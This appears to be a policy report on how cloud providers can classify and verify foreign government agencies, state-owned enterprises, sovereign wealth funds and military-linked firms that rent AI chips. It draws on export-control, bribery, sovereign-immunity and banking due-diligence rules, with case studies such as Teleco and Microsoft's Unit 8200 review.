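
No single law uses all four classes. The tests that separate them come from laws and standards on bribery, lawsuits, subsidies and corporate governance, and some of the tests are poorly suited to renting computing power. The verifier starts with what the customer does, then looks at its legal form, its owners and who can direct it. In every case, the verifier must also find out whom the customer works for.

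### Government agencies and the test of function

BIS already defines government customers for exports of encryption products. Its definition, in *Government end users*, covers central, regional and local departments and any other body performing governmental functions, including state research institutes, public universities and state-owned arms makers. It excludes telecom operators, banks, transport companies, broadcasters, civilian hospitals, shops and most industrial firms, even when the state owns them.

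BIS also sorts these customers by sensitivity. Statistics offices, weather services, postal services and museums are "less sensitive", as are all local and provincial bodies, including their police. The "more sensitive" list includes armed forces, intelligence services and national police, but also finance ministries, foreign ministries, courts, and science agencies with their national laboratories.

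BIS's lists need adjusting for cloud compute. A finance ministry's tax database raises none of the concerns that AI chips do, although BIS classes the ministry as more sensitive. A provincial police force that wants chips to search camera footage deserves more scrutiny than its place on the less sensitive list suggests. National laboratories belong on the more sensitive list, since they may well want to train models.

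Legal form is a weaker guide to a customer's relation to a state. Many agencies are part of the state itself, but others are separate legal persons. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, the American law on suing foreign states, count a separate legal person as part of a foreign state if it is an "organ" of that state or the state is its majority owner. A space agency with its own registration number and bank account can be as much a part of the government as the ministry above it.

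The same act contains a distinction that could mislead a verifier. A state generally loses its immunity in disputes over its commercial activity, which courts judge "by what it is, not why", in the words of PolicyRisk's *Title 28, §1603*. Businesses rent servers too, so a provider could probably sue a foreign ministry over an unpaid bill. But renting servers does not make the ministry a business, and for chips the reason for the rental matters most.

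### State-owned enterprises and the test of control

The most widely used definition of a state-owned enterprise comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) covers any undertaking that national law recognises as an enterprise and in which the state exercises ownership or control. A corporation created by a special law also counts if a large part of its activity is economic, meaning that it offers goods or services in a market and a private operator could, at least in principle, do the same for profit. A monopoly can qualify. Compulsory government fees do not normally count as sales, which distinguishes a passport office from a power company.

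A state normally controls a company if it is the final owner of most of the voting rights or has an equivalent power, such as the right to appoint most of the board or the chief executive, or a veto that gives it decisive influence. The OECD judges golden shares, which carry special powers, by how much power they confer. A minority stake can amount to control if, for example, a shareholders' agreement adds to the state's power. Ordinary regulation does not count as control, however strict it is, because counting it would put private companies such as heavily regulated banks in this class. Temporary state ownership during a bankruptcy normally does not count either.

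American bribery law uses a different test. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids bribing foreign officials, including employees of a government's "instrumentality", but Congress did not define that word. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, defined it in *United States v Joel Esquenazi and Carlos Rodriguez* (2014). The defendants owned a Florida company that bought phone minutes from Teleco, Haiti's telecom operator, and owed it more than $400,000. They paid one Teleco director and his associates about $822,000 through the company, and Teleco reduced their company's bills by more than $2 million. On appeal, the two men argued that Teleco was not part of the Haitian state.

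The court held that an instrumentality is an entity that a foreign government controls and that performs a function which this government treats as its own. To judge control, it looked at:

- how the government formally designates the entity
- whether the government has a majority interest
- whether it can hire and fire the people in charge
- whether profits go to the treasury and the treasury covers losses
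- how long all this has been so

To assess the entity's function, it considered whether the entity has a monopoly, receives subsidies and serves the public at large, and whether the public and the government see its work as governmental.

The defendants wanted to limit the word to traditional, core functions of government. The court refused, partly because of an exception in the act for small payments that speed up routine official work. Congress had listed "providing phone service" as an example of such work, and the exception would have been pointless if nobody at a phone company could be a foreign official. The court also relied on an OECD convention against bribery, whose official commentary treats the staff of a state-controlled company as performing a public function unless the company trades on normal commercial terms, without preferential subsidies or other privileges.

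Under that reasoning, the OECD can class a company as a state-owned enterprise while an American prosecutor treats it as part of the government. The law firm Willkie notes that enforcement authorities have counted utilities, oil and gas companies and hospitals as part of government. The ruling binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, although Ropes & Gray, in *Court Issues Rare Guidance on When State-Owned Enterprises Are Instrumentalities* (2014), expected it to influence judges and prosecutors nationwide. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Esquenazi v. United States* (2014). The ruling's lists of factors are also less help in close cases than they appear, because the appeals court gave the factors no weights and thought Teleco would qualify under almost any definition.

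For a verifier, the most useful part of the case is a pair of declarations from Haiti's prime minister. Just after the jury convicted the two men, he stated that Teleco "has never been and until now is not a State enterprise". At the time of the bribes, Haiti's central bank owned 97 percent of the company, as it had since the early 1970s, and the president appointed the whole board. In the second declaration, the prime minister explained that he had meant only that no law specifically designated Teleco as a public institution. A company can lack that designation and still be controlled by the state. A provider that accepts an official letter in place of a share register and a list of who appoints the board could, in good faith, mistake a state-controlled company for a private one.

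*Building a global dataset on state-owned enterprises* (Arikan, Medina and Ruiz Casas, 2026) applies one definition across all countries because national definitions and reporting standards differ. A customer that answers "no" to "Are you a state-owned enterprise?" on a form may therefore be correct under its own law. It is better to ask who holds the votes and who appoints the chief executive.

### Sovereign wealth funds and the test of purpose

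Unlike a state-owned enterprise, which sells goods or services, a sovereign wealth fund holds assets. The usual definition comes from the Santiago Principles of 2008, 24 guidelines that a group of these funds drew up with the International Monetary Fund. It describes the funds, as quoted in Global SWF's *Call for Action* (2023), as "special purpose investment funds or arrangements" that the general government owns and has created for a macroeconomic purpose, to hold and manage assets for financial ends. The purpose might be to save oil income for later generations or to steady the budget when prices fall. The definition excludes the currency reserves that central banks hold for monetary policy, pension funds for government employees, and ordinary state-owned enterprises.

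Andrew Rozanov, who offered an early definition of sovereign wealth funds in 2005, wrote that there is no typical fund, since they differ in structure, aims and openness, among other things. Some hold small stakes in thousands of listed companies and direct none of them. Others build national industries and may own the AI developer that is asking for chips.

The *Santiago Principles* of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF) give a verifier two things to request from a fund. The first two principles call for a sound legal framework and a defined, published policy purpose. A fund that cannot produce either fails an easy test, but producing both proves little, because members adopt the principles voluntarily and subject to local law. The principles also call for funds to invest on the basis of financial risk and return, but a fund that commits to this may still own a developer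 with a national mission.

The Santiago definition covers funds and sets no minimum stake for calling a company state-linked. A U.S. rule on battery subsidies offers one possible threshold. Congress barred the subsidies from going to a "foreign entity of concern", which includes any foreign entity that the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea owns, controls or directs. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Interpretation of Foreign Entity of Concern* (2024) treats a government as controlling a company if it holds at least 25 percent of the votes, the equity or the board seats.

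The department treats the three measures separately, so a government with 20 percent of the votes, 10 percent of the equity and 15 percent of the board is counted as holding 20 percent, which is below the threshold. But the department adds together the holdings of different state bodies, national and local. If a city fund owns 15 percent of a start-up and a state-owned national steel company owns 12 percent, the state holds 27 percent. The department multiplies minority stakes along a chain of ownership, so a government with 25 percent of a company that holds 40 percent of another is counted as holding 10 percent of the second. It counts a majority stake in full. It also counts the stakes of senior officials and their close relatives as the government's.

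The department chose its threshold after finding that governments and officials had meaningful influence over decisions at the battery companies it examined, where they together held between 25 and 50 percent. It did not count subsidies, grants or state loans because it could find no clear line that companies could apply. One commenter objected that a government could avoid the threshold by cutting its stake to 24.9 percent, and the department replied that it would regard this as a desirable dilution of state control.

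That answer makes sense for a programme meant to reduce a few governments' control of battery supply. It makes less sense for chips, because a government can ask an AI developer for its models just as easily after selling 0.1 percent of the company. The department contrasted its aim with that of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, under which the Commerce Department tries to keep semiconductor technology from the same governments. A cloud provider can sensibly use 25 percent as its threshold for calling a company state-backed and asking to see the shareholders' agreement. Below that, it should still ask whether the fund has a veto or can appoint directors.

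### Private firms with military ties

These ownership tests miss a founder-owned company that builds targeting software for an army. To identify such a company, the verifier needs to know whom it serves. Section 744.21 of BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) applies this kind of test by restricting exports to military end users in China, Russia and a few other countries. The term covers the armed services, national police, and any person or entity whose actions are intended to support military end uses, including the development, production, operation, maintenance and repair of military items.

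The section governs exports, so it does not by itself forbid renting chips to such a firm. It is still the best available definition of the class, because it distinguishes a company that repairs tanks from one that sells office chairs to a barracks. Like most private customers, the chair seller belongs to none of the four classes. The test is weakest for general-purpose work. If a company translates foreign documents for both publishers and an intelligence service, only some of its work supports the military, and a provider usually has to rely on the company's own account of the proportions.

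### Six hard cases

The table applies five of the tests to customers that do not fit neatly. In the last column, the state is assumed to be one of the four that the Energy Department's rule covers, and only stakes and board seats count. (A company with its headquarters in China would meet the rule anyway.)

| Customer | Government end user (BIS) | Instrumentality, bribery law | Agency or instrumentality, immunity act | State-owned enterprise (OECD) | 25 percent test |
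|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National oil company, the state holds all shares | No | Very likely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telecom operator, the central bank holds 97 percent | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| University that the armed forces run | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Broadcaster with a compulsory licence fee and an independent board | No | Doubtful | Perhaps, as an organ | Probably not | Depends on who appoints the board |
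| Start-up, two state investors hold 27 percent | No | Very unlikely | No | Only if they can direct it | Yes |
| Founder-owned contractor that sells only to a defence ministry | No | Unlikely | No | Rarely | No |

**The oil company** is a state-owned enterprise under the OECD definition. Four tests cover it, but BIS's does not because it leaves out industrial firms. Its trading subsidiary in Singapore is harder to classify. Under the immunity act, a company formed under the law of a third country cannot be an instrumentality, so the subsidiary does not qualify even though the oil company owns all of it. The verifier should ignore that result because the act determines who may claim a state's protection in court, and a subsidiary without that protection can still pass computing power to its parent.

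**The telecom operator.** This is Teleco as it stood when the bribes were paid, and the American tests give different results for it. Prosecutors proved that it was an instrumentality, but BIS's encryption definition excludes telecom companies by name. Its status under the immunity act is doubtful. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court required the state itself to own the majority directly, and an appeals court then denied immunity to South Korean banks that the government owned only indirectly, according to vLex's *Sovereign Immunity*. The central bank's ownership might therefore not count as the state's, although the operator could still qualify as an organ. For a cloud provider, the operator is a state-owned enterprise that may also run networks for the police or the army, so the provider should ask which of these the rented chips would serve.

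The military university is a government agency with military ties and meets four of the five tests. Civilian universities with defence laboratories are harder to classify. Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, which sought or rented Nvidia chips in 2026, answer to a civilian ministry. BIS puts higher education on its less sensitive list but excludes government research institutes and any institution that makes or distributes arms. A provider needs the same exception, and it has to check the laboratory that will use the chips as well as the university that signs the contract.

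A broadcaster's class depends on how it is funded and who makes its appointments. A compulsory licence fee is not a market sale under the OECD guidelines, so a broadcaster funded by one is probably not a state-owned enterprise, but a state-owned broadcaster funded by advertising is. If the government appoints the editors and dictates the news, the broadcaster is in substance an agency, whatever its statute calls it. A licence-funded broadcaster with an independent board belongs in none of the classes, and the provider can treat it as it would a private television company.

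The start-up falls under only the Energy Department's test. The provider should classify it as state-backed if either investor is a sovereign wealth fund. If neither is, the provider should record the stakes and treat the company as private. Either way, the shareholders' agreement is useful because it shows whether the investors have special rights. Without such rights, two investors who together hold 27 percent can do little against a founder with 73 percent. With a veto over the budget and the choice of chief executive, they might control the company, and the OECD would then count it as a state-owned enterprise.

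All five tests miss or nearly miss the defence contractor, the customer that most directly raises the worry about military use. The OECD allows that contracts may confer control "in exceptional cases", and a ministry that is a company's only buyer might come close. Under the Energy Department's separate test for contracts, one party has effective control if it can, for example, decide how much the other produces or who may buy the output. Defence contracts often contain such terms. But the military end-user test is simpler to apply, and the contractor plainly meets it.

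### Why one label is not enough

Each class raises a different main worry, and the documents that settle one are often useless for another.

| Class | Main worry | First documents to request |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Intelligence, police or military use behind a civilian name | The law or decree that set it up; proof that the signatory may bind it |
| State-owned enterprise | Capacity passing to other parts of a state group | Share register; articles of association; who appoints the board and chief executive |
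| Sovereign wealth fund or company it backs | A very large training run, perhaps with an undisclosed partner | The fund's founding law and published purpose; the company's shareholders' agreement |
| Private firm with military ties | Models for weapons, targeting or intelligence | Main customers; defence contracts; a written description of the work |

Suppose a state-owned shipyard asks for 200 H100s to simulate hulls. A provider that classifies it only as a state-owned enterprise asks for the share register, finds that a ministry ultimately owns the yard, and ends the check without learning whether the yard builds ferries or frigates. If it builds frigates, the customer belongs to two classes, and the provider needs the documents for both.

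Customers often fall into more than one category. If a sovereign wealth fund owns 60 percent of an AI developer, the developer is both a fund-backed company and, by the OECD definition, a state-owned enterprise, because the state can own a business through a holding company. A state arms maker is a state-owned enterprise with military ties, and BIS also counts it as a government customer. The provider should therefore record each customer's function, form, ownership, control and clients separately.

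Those answers also need dates, because a customer's relation to a state can change. Haiti appointed only two members of Teleco's board when the company began in 1968, took 97 percent ownership a few years later, and privatised it in 2009 or 2010. Ownership can change much faster. A customer that was a private start-up when it opened its account may have a state fund as its largest shareholder by the time it asks for more chips.

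## Verifying a foreign government agency, allied or not

A ministry that opens a cloud account in its own name has declared its tie to a state, so the provider has no chain of ownership to trace. The provider must still confirm that the agency exists, that the signer has authority to bind it, which bodies will use the chips, and which contractor, if any, is acting as an intermediary. It must also decide whether to apply these checks to friendly governments. Banks have dealt with both problems for years, and some of their solutions would also work for cloud providers.

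### Four checks on a declared agency

Suppose the weather service of a European country asks to rent 64 H100s for a year to train a forecasting model.

To confirm that a foreign agency exists, the provider should look up the law or decree that created it, which most states publish in an official gazette, and its line in the state budget. These are better proof than company registers, which seldom list ministries or weather services. The provider should find the documents itself instead of accepting copies, then call the agency on a number from a government directory, not the one on the application.

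An official email address is much weaker proof. An impostor can register a domain that differs from the real one by a hyphen, or obtain a real government domain by fraud. In 2019 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a researcher had obtained a .gov domain, which only American public bodies may use, for the town of Exeter, Rhode Island, by filling in the application in the mayor's name. The US government began to require notarised signatures on applications the following March. Hackers also take over genuine mailboxes. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave user data to hackers posing as police officers, apparently through the hacked email accounts of real police forces. A reply from the right address therefore shows only that someone controls the mailbox. Calling an independently found number or asking the country's embassy would probably catch all of these tricks.

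**Authority to sign.** A genuine official may lack the power to commit the agency to a contract. The agency's founding law usually gives that power to its head, who delegates it in writing, often with a spending limit. The provider should ask for the delegation and confirm it with the agency's legal or finance department, because the signatory's own office might vouch for a false one. This check is weakest against an insider who uses real letterhead to rent chips for a friend's company. The provider should also check the source of payment, since public bodies normally pay from a treasury account. If a private firm pays, the provider should find out why.

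An official's authority to act for an agency can also end suddenly. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the Afghan ministries kept their names and email domains, but many of the officials who had signed for them had fled. Google temporarily locked some Afghan government accounts. A provider that had verified those ministries in July would still have had accurate records of each agency, but it could have been taking instructions from people it had never verified.

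**Users.** Many governments buy computing through one central office, so a digital ministry may sign the contract for users that include the security service. Even a weather service can have military clients, as in Britain, where it belonged to the Ministry of Defence until 2011. The provider should ask for a list of the bodies that will use the chips, give each its own account, and require notice before the agency adds another. It can then compare log-ins with the list, but this won't show whether the weather service passes a finished model to the air force.

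**The contractor.** Governments often buy through a systems company or a reseller, and the provider may never speak to the agency. The reseller's word is poor evidence, because the reseller earns more if the provider believes it. A reseller may also overstate a real agency's order. For example, it might show that the weather service placed an order, then ask for 400 H100s when the service ordered only 64. If the other 336 went to a Chinese company, their 5.3 million TPP would use up more than two-fifths of the remote access rule's threshold. The provider can guard against this by getting the quantity, dates and user names directly from the agency. Many governments also publish contract awards, which give an independent figure for the price.

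### How banks treat public bodies

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) requires banks to identify each individual who owns 25 percent or more of a company that opens an account, and one individual who runs it. The rule exempts American public bodies, as well as foreign departments, agencies and political subdivisions that engage "only in governmental rather than commercial activities", according to eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*. The bank still has to identify the agency itself.

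FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) explains why some foreign government agencies are exempt from beneficial ownership checks. Commenters had pointed out that a public body has no individual owners and that the official who runs it usually lives abroad, where an American bank would struggle to verify an identity. They wanted state-owned enterprises and supranational organisations exempted too. FinCEN accepted the argument only for bodies whose work is purely governmental. It refused to exempt supranational organisations because it knew of no settled definition of them.

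Dechert's *FinCEN Issues FAQs for Customer Due Diligence Rule; Compliance Required in May* reports that FinCEN later defined governmental activity as "the direct exercise of legislative, executive, or judicial authority" without taking profits from it. The activities of sovereign wealth funds, state airlines and state oil companies do not meet this definition.

FinCEN took the distinction from the law of sovereign immunity but did not want counter staff to analyse that law. A bank may therefore accept the customer's own claim to be exempt, as FinCEN (2018) confirmed, unless it knows facts that reasonably cast doubt on the claim. If an exempt agency owns 25 percent or more of a company, the bank also need not name any individual for that stake. A company wholly owned by a ministry may thus give the bank only the name of its chief executive.

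In February 2026 FinCEN loosened the rule so that banks no longer have to check a customer's owners again each time the customer opens another account. Congress had told FinCEN to propose a revision of the whole rule by January 2025, but it had not done so by March 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026).

British firms follow guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), which the country's financial trade associations set up. JMLSG (2020) lists what a firm should obtain from a public body:

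- its full name and address
- its nature and status, for example overseas government or treaty organisation
- the name of its home state authority
- the names of its directors or their equivalents

The firm should also understand how the body relates to that authority and confirm that the person it deals with has permission to act. If the firm reasonably expects there to be no beneficial owner, as with a government agency, it need not verify a senior official instead, but it must record its steps and its reasons. The firm may apply lighter checks to governments in countries it has judged low-risk. JMLSG also warns that after a change of government, a firm dealing with a sovereign wealth fund should confirm who may now give instructions, and this warning suits any ministry.

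In September, JMLSG sent the British Treasury amended text on verifying people who claim to act for a customer, according to A&O Shearman's *JMLSG publishes revisions to Part 1 of AML/CFT guidance* (2026).

American rules for embassies' bank accounts are an even closer parallel to a cloud contract. The FFIEC, the council of US bank regulators, tells examiners in *Embassy, Foreign Consulate, and Foreign Mission Accounts* that each account, whether a defence attaché's or a cultural office's, should have the foreign government's written authorisation and a stated official purpose. Signs of higher risk include activity that does not fit the stated purpose and official business run through personal accounts.

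### What carries over to computing power

The rules for embassy bank accounts apply almost unchanged to foreign agencies buying computing power. A provider can require written authorisation, tie the account to a purpose such as weather forecasting, and ask about any work that does not fit. *Guidance on Accepting Accounts from Foreign Embassies, Consulates and Missions* (2011), issued by FinCEN and the bank regulators, also recommends written terms of use and limited-purpose accounts, for example for rent and payroll only. The equivalent for a ministry is a cloud account with ordinary processors, a cap on AI chips and no right to resell. The British practice of recording why a customer has no beneficial owner takes little effort and saves the next reviewer from starting again.

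FinCEN's exemption is poorly suited to companies that rent out AI chips. FinCEN designed it to counter money laundering, where the risk lies in individuals who hide behind a legal entity. An army or a signals intelligence agency qualifies because it has no hidden owner and exercises executive authority without profit. A state airline doesn't qualify, though it is usually the smaller worry for a chip provider. A provider that copied the exemption would relax its checks on the government customers that most need them.

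The country ratings have the same flaw. A state with clean banks and little corruption may run an ambitious military AI programme, which a money-laundering rating does not measure.

Relying on the customer's word is also riskier for a chip exporter than for a bank. Both are in trouble if they ignore contrary facts, but for the exporter, missing information is also a red flag. A provider can accept a ministry's word that it has no private owners, since this hardly ever matters, but it needs evidence to support the ministry's claim that no contractor will share the chips.

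### Should allied governments be exempt?

The case for exempting allies from full checks starts with their lower risk. A treaty partner's finance ministry is unlikely to give China's army access to rented chips, and its government will respond to Washington if something goes wrong. Export licensing already favours friendly countries. Fully checking every Danish or Japanese agency would cost money and might offend governments that share intelligence with the United States every day. A provider with limited staff would do better to have them check trading companies with no track record.

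Allied status is a reason for lighter checks, but not for skipping them. The first practical difficulty is deciding which countries count as allies, because BIS keeps several lists. Country Group A:1 mainly follows membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control club. Countries in Group A:5 can receive many controlled items under a broad licence exception. Neither group includes Israel, which is in A:6, a group with narrower privileges. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used yet another list, which Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes as 18 allied countries. That list left out Israel and most NATO members.

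| Government | Defence relationship with the United States | Group A:5 | The 18 of January 2025 | One of five countries BIS singled out for diversion risk, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | NATO | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poland | NATO | Yes | No | No |
| India | Partner, no defence treaty | Yes | No | No |
| Taiwan | No treaty; buys US arms | No | Yes | No |
| Israel | Major non-NATO ally | No | No | No |
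| Singapore | Partner, no defence treaty | No | No | Yes |
| Thailand | Major non-NATO ally | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil | Major non-NATO ally | No | No | Yes |

Only the United Kingdom is a friend on every measure. The United States formally designates Thailand and Brazil as major non-NATO allies, yet both are among the five countries in the last column. Their listing is evidence more about companies there than about their ministries, but a ministry that buys through a local reseller depends on those companies.

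The lists also change. BIS moved India from A:6 to A:5 in 2018 and removed Hong Kong from A:6 in 2020. The November rule rescinded the 18-country list along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule, according to National Law Review. Afghanistan was a major non-NATO ally from 2012 until 2022, including about a year under Taliban rule. An allied government can also have agencies under sanctions. In December 2020 the United States sanctioned the defence procurement agency of Turkey, a NATO member in Group A:5, for buying a Russian air defence system. A provider that approved agencies of A:5 governments without screening their names would have missed it.

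A cloud company cannot send a request through treaty channels, which run between governments. It can ask the customer's embassy to confirm an order, and an ally's embassy will probably reply. Good relations therefore make checks easier, which weakens the claim that checking allies costs too much. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, the price in one Chinese university's award, the weather service's 64 chips would cost about 5.6 million yuan (roughly $800,000) a year. A few hours of calls and document searches would cost very little by comparison. For a town council that spends $50 a month on web hosting, the same work would be a significant expense relative to the order, so a provider can reasonably do almost no checking.

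Asking for written authorisation need not cause offence. Embassies in Washington, from allied and unfriendly countries alike, tolerate such requests from American banks. Refusing embassies service seems to have caused more friction. Several large American banks closed embassies' accounts in 2010, and in the 2011 guidance that followed, regulators said they did not expect banks to treat every mission as high-risk and would not order closures except in extraordinary circumstances.

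Even governments that everyone agrees are allies have intelligence services, and some of the bodies that rent chips for those services have names that don't reveal the connection. American export law hardly restricts these allied customers, but a provider may have its own rules on surveillance. If it exempted allied governments from verification, it would not learn that those rules applied.

The other objection to the exemption is that impostors could claim it. A provider cannot know that a customer qualifies without establishing that it is a real agency and that the signatory is authorized to act for it. I find no good answer to this objection in the argument for exemption.

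An exemption for allied governments can therefore cover only the later questions, such as ownership. If it also covered the identity check, anyone with a forged letterhead would have a reason to claim to be a Danish ministry.

A workable rule would drop the ownership questions for allied agencies and scale the remaining checks to the size of the order, but would not extend this concession to defence and intelligence bodies.

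### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In the best-documented dispute over an allied agency's cloud account, nobody doubted the customer's identity. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's Azure cloud in a system for monitoring Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The agency was Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. The Associated Press had already published an investigation of the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products in February, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance*.

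Microsoft said in May that a first review had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It opened a second review nine days after the Guardian article. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting and had disabled some subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. He cited Microsoft's standard terms, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

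Microsoft reviewed its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages without opening the customer's files. From these records it could see how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that the ministry used AI services, but not whether the stored files were phone calls, or whose. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The company inferred how the ministry was using its services from the ministry's consumption and from what journalists had published. The inference was reasonable, but Microsoft did not independently confirm what the files contained.

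Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian article, before Microsoft cut off its access, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Guardian's account in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions.

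None of the four checks would have stopped this customer at the start. The ministry existed, its officials had authority to sign, and a defence ministry's list of users might have named only the ministry itself. A closer review of the account might have helped later, because Microsoft had the storage figures all along. A provider can set a threshold for growth in storage or chip use, above which staff ask the agency for an explanation, without reading its files.

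Providers can also sign contracts that give up the power Microsoft used to suspend service. Amazon and Google supply cloud services to the Israeli government under a joint 2021 contract called Project Nimbus. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract bars them from suspending service even if an Israeli body breaks their terms of use. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

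### Secrecy, immunity and data embassies

An agency may be unable to explain its work because its own law makes the details secret, but it can still be expected to answer some questions. A defence ministry can state whether rented chips will serve logistics, translation or intelligence without describing any operation, just as an embassy's defence attaché can tell a bank that an account pays for office costs. It can also accept limits on quantity and a ban on sharing. If the agency won't do even that, the provider knows only who the customer is and has to weigh the request on that basis. Some providers employ staff with security clearances, but the clearances usually come from the provider's own government, and another state has little reason to brief those staff.

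Sovereign immunity limits what a provider can do after a breach. A provider can usually sue a foreign ministry over an unpaid bill, but collecting a judgment is harder. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act gives a state 60 days to answer a suit, while a company normally has 21. It lets creditors seize a state's property in the United States only in limited cases, mainly where the state has waived its protection or used the property for the business in dispute. Creditors cannot seize military property. A provider should therefore ask for a written waiver or payment in advance. Its strongest remedy is to switch off the chips, which it can do without going to court.

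A data embassy makes inspection harder still. It is a data center, or part of one, where the host country protects another state's data much as it would an embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to set up the first one in 2017, to keep copies of essential Estonian records safe if an attack or invasion disabled servers in Estonia. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without Estonia's consent. The model draws on the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, under which a mission's archives are inviolable wherever they are.

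This is harmless for backups of a land register, but with AI chips a state could train a large model in a room that neither the host's police nor an American export official could enter. Immunity would not protect the seller of the chips. If the data center were outside the United States, the shipment would still be an export, and the exporter would still need to know who would use the chips. The exporter and the operator should settle inspection rights and reporting before the chips arrive, because afterwards the guest state can refuse. This may soon matter in practice. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia, whose state-backed companies are building large AI data centers, published a draft law that would let foreign governments apply their own law to data centers there.

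### Governments that depend on foreign providers

The governments being checked have their own reason to distrust American providers. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. In June a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director to guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent, and he said he could not. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

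These fears affect verification. A list of the agencies that use a cloud, with their contacts and purposes, is useful to a foreign intelligence service, and a provider can be forced to hand it over. An allied ministry that hesitates over a long questionnaire may therefore be protecting itself rather than hiding a military user. A provider can ease this concern by collecting only what each check needs, keeping the file in the customer's country where possible, and letting the ministry confirm sensitive points orally to a named person.

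Dependence also makes a mistaken refusal more harmful. Ukraine changed its law a week before the Russian invasion of February 2022 so that its ministries could move data to foreign clouds, and they copied registers abroad during the fighting. A provider that had taken two months to verify them would have been too late. Contracts can let a provider quickly open a provisional account, limited to storage and ordinary processors, while it finishes its checks. Contracts can also promise notice and time to retrieve data before any suspension, unless the law requires the provider to act at once.

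## Screening lists and adding up ownership

Once a provider has established a customer's real name, it can check that name against the US government's lists of restricted foreign parties. The effect of a match depends on the list. A match on the Treasury's sanctions list rules out a cloud contract, because the sanctions cover services. The Commerce Department's lists restrict goods, software and technology, so a company on them can often still rent chips. The provider also has to know who owns the customer, because some of these restrictions apply to a company through its owners even if the company itself is not listed.

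### What each list does to a customer

The Treasury's list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. OFAC, the office that runs it, forbids US persons to deal in the property of anyone on it without permission, and it counts contracts and services as property. An American provider therefore needs OFAC's permission to rent any computing power to a listed party. The ban doesn't cover a foreign provider that keeps its business out of the United States, but under many sanctions programmes OFAC can blacklist a foreigner for supplying services to a blocked party, as the Bureau of Industry and Security notes in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025).

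The Entity List restricts shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send US-controlled items when a listed party is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user, and it usually presumes that it will refuse. Some entries cover only certain items, so the provider has to read the entry as well as the name. American companies can still deal with listed parties, but every such dealing carries a red flag, according to the agency's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote.

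The Military End-User List names some of the armed forces' suppliers and other military bodies to which section 744.21 restricts exports. The list is intentionally incomplete. The section also applies to military end users that BIS has not named, so it may still cover a customer that does not appear on the list.

BIS also keeps an Unverified List of parties whose use of American goods it could not fully check, and being listed there is a red flag. Its Denied Persons List contains parties that have lost their export privileges. The government's free Consolidated Screening List lets users search the Commerce, State and Treasury lists together. The Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies serves another purpose and has to be searched separately.

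### Whether a listed company may still rent computing power

A cloud provider may usually rent computing power to a company on either of the two Commerce lists, provided the amount is modest and the provider sends the company no controlled software or technology. The lists restrict items, and under BIS's 2009 advice, a provider that rents out computing capacity isn't sending the user any items. WilmerHale describes the November remote access rule as an exception to that advice, which implies that the advice still holds for other rentals.

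The exception applies above 12,000,000 TPP, but it depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and a listing makes no difference. For example, BIS put two Singapore companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed is a cloud company that US authorities have investigated over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Apex Enterprise Solutions belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Chips that Apex rents count towards the threshold because Alibaba has its headquarters in China. Chips that Megaspeed rents would count only if its ultimate parent were in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or if it were renting on behalf of a company there.

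The table assumes a data center outside the United States with 10,000 H100s and no other customers from embargoed countries. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million.

| Customer | Rents 100 H100s | Rents 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Company on the SDN List | Forbidden to a US provider; a foreign one risks sanctions | The same |
| Chinese company on the Entity List or Military End-User List | No licence for the rental; red flag | Licence under section 744.24 |
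| Chinese company on no list | No licence | Licence under section 744.24 |
| Entity List company with its ultimate parent in Singapore | No licence for the rental; red flag | No licence, unless it acts for a covered company; red flag |

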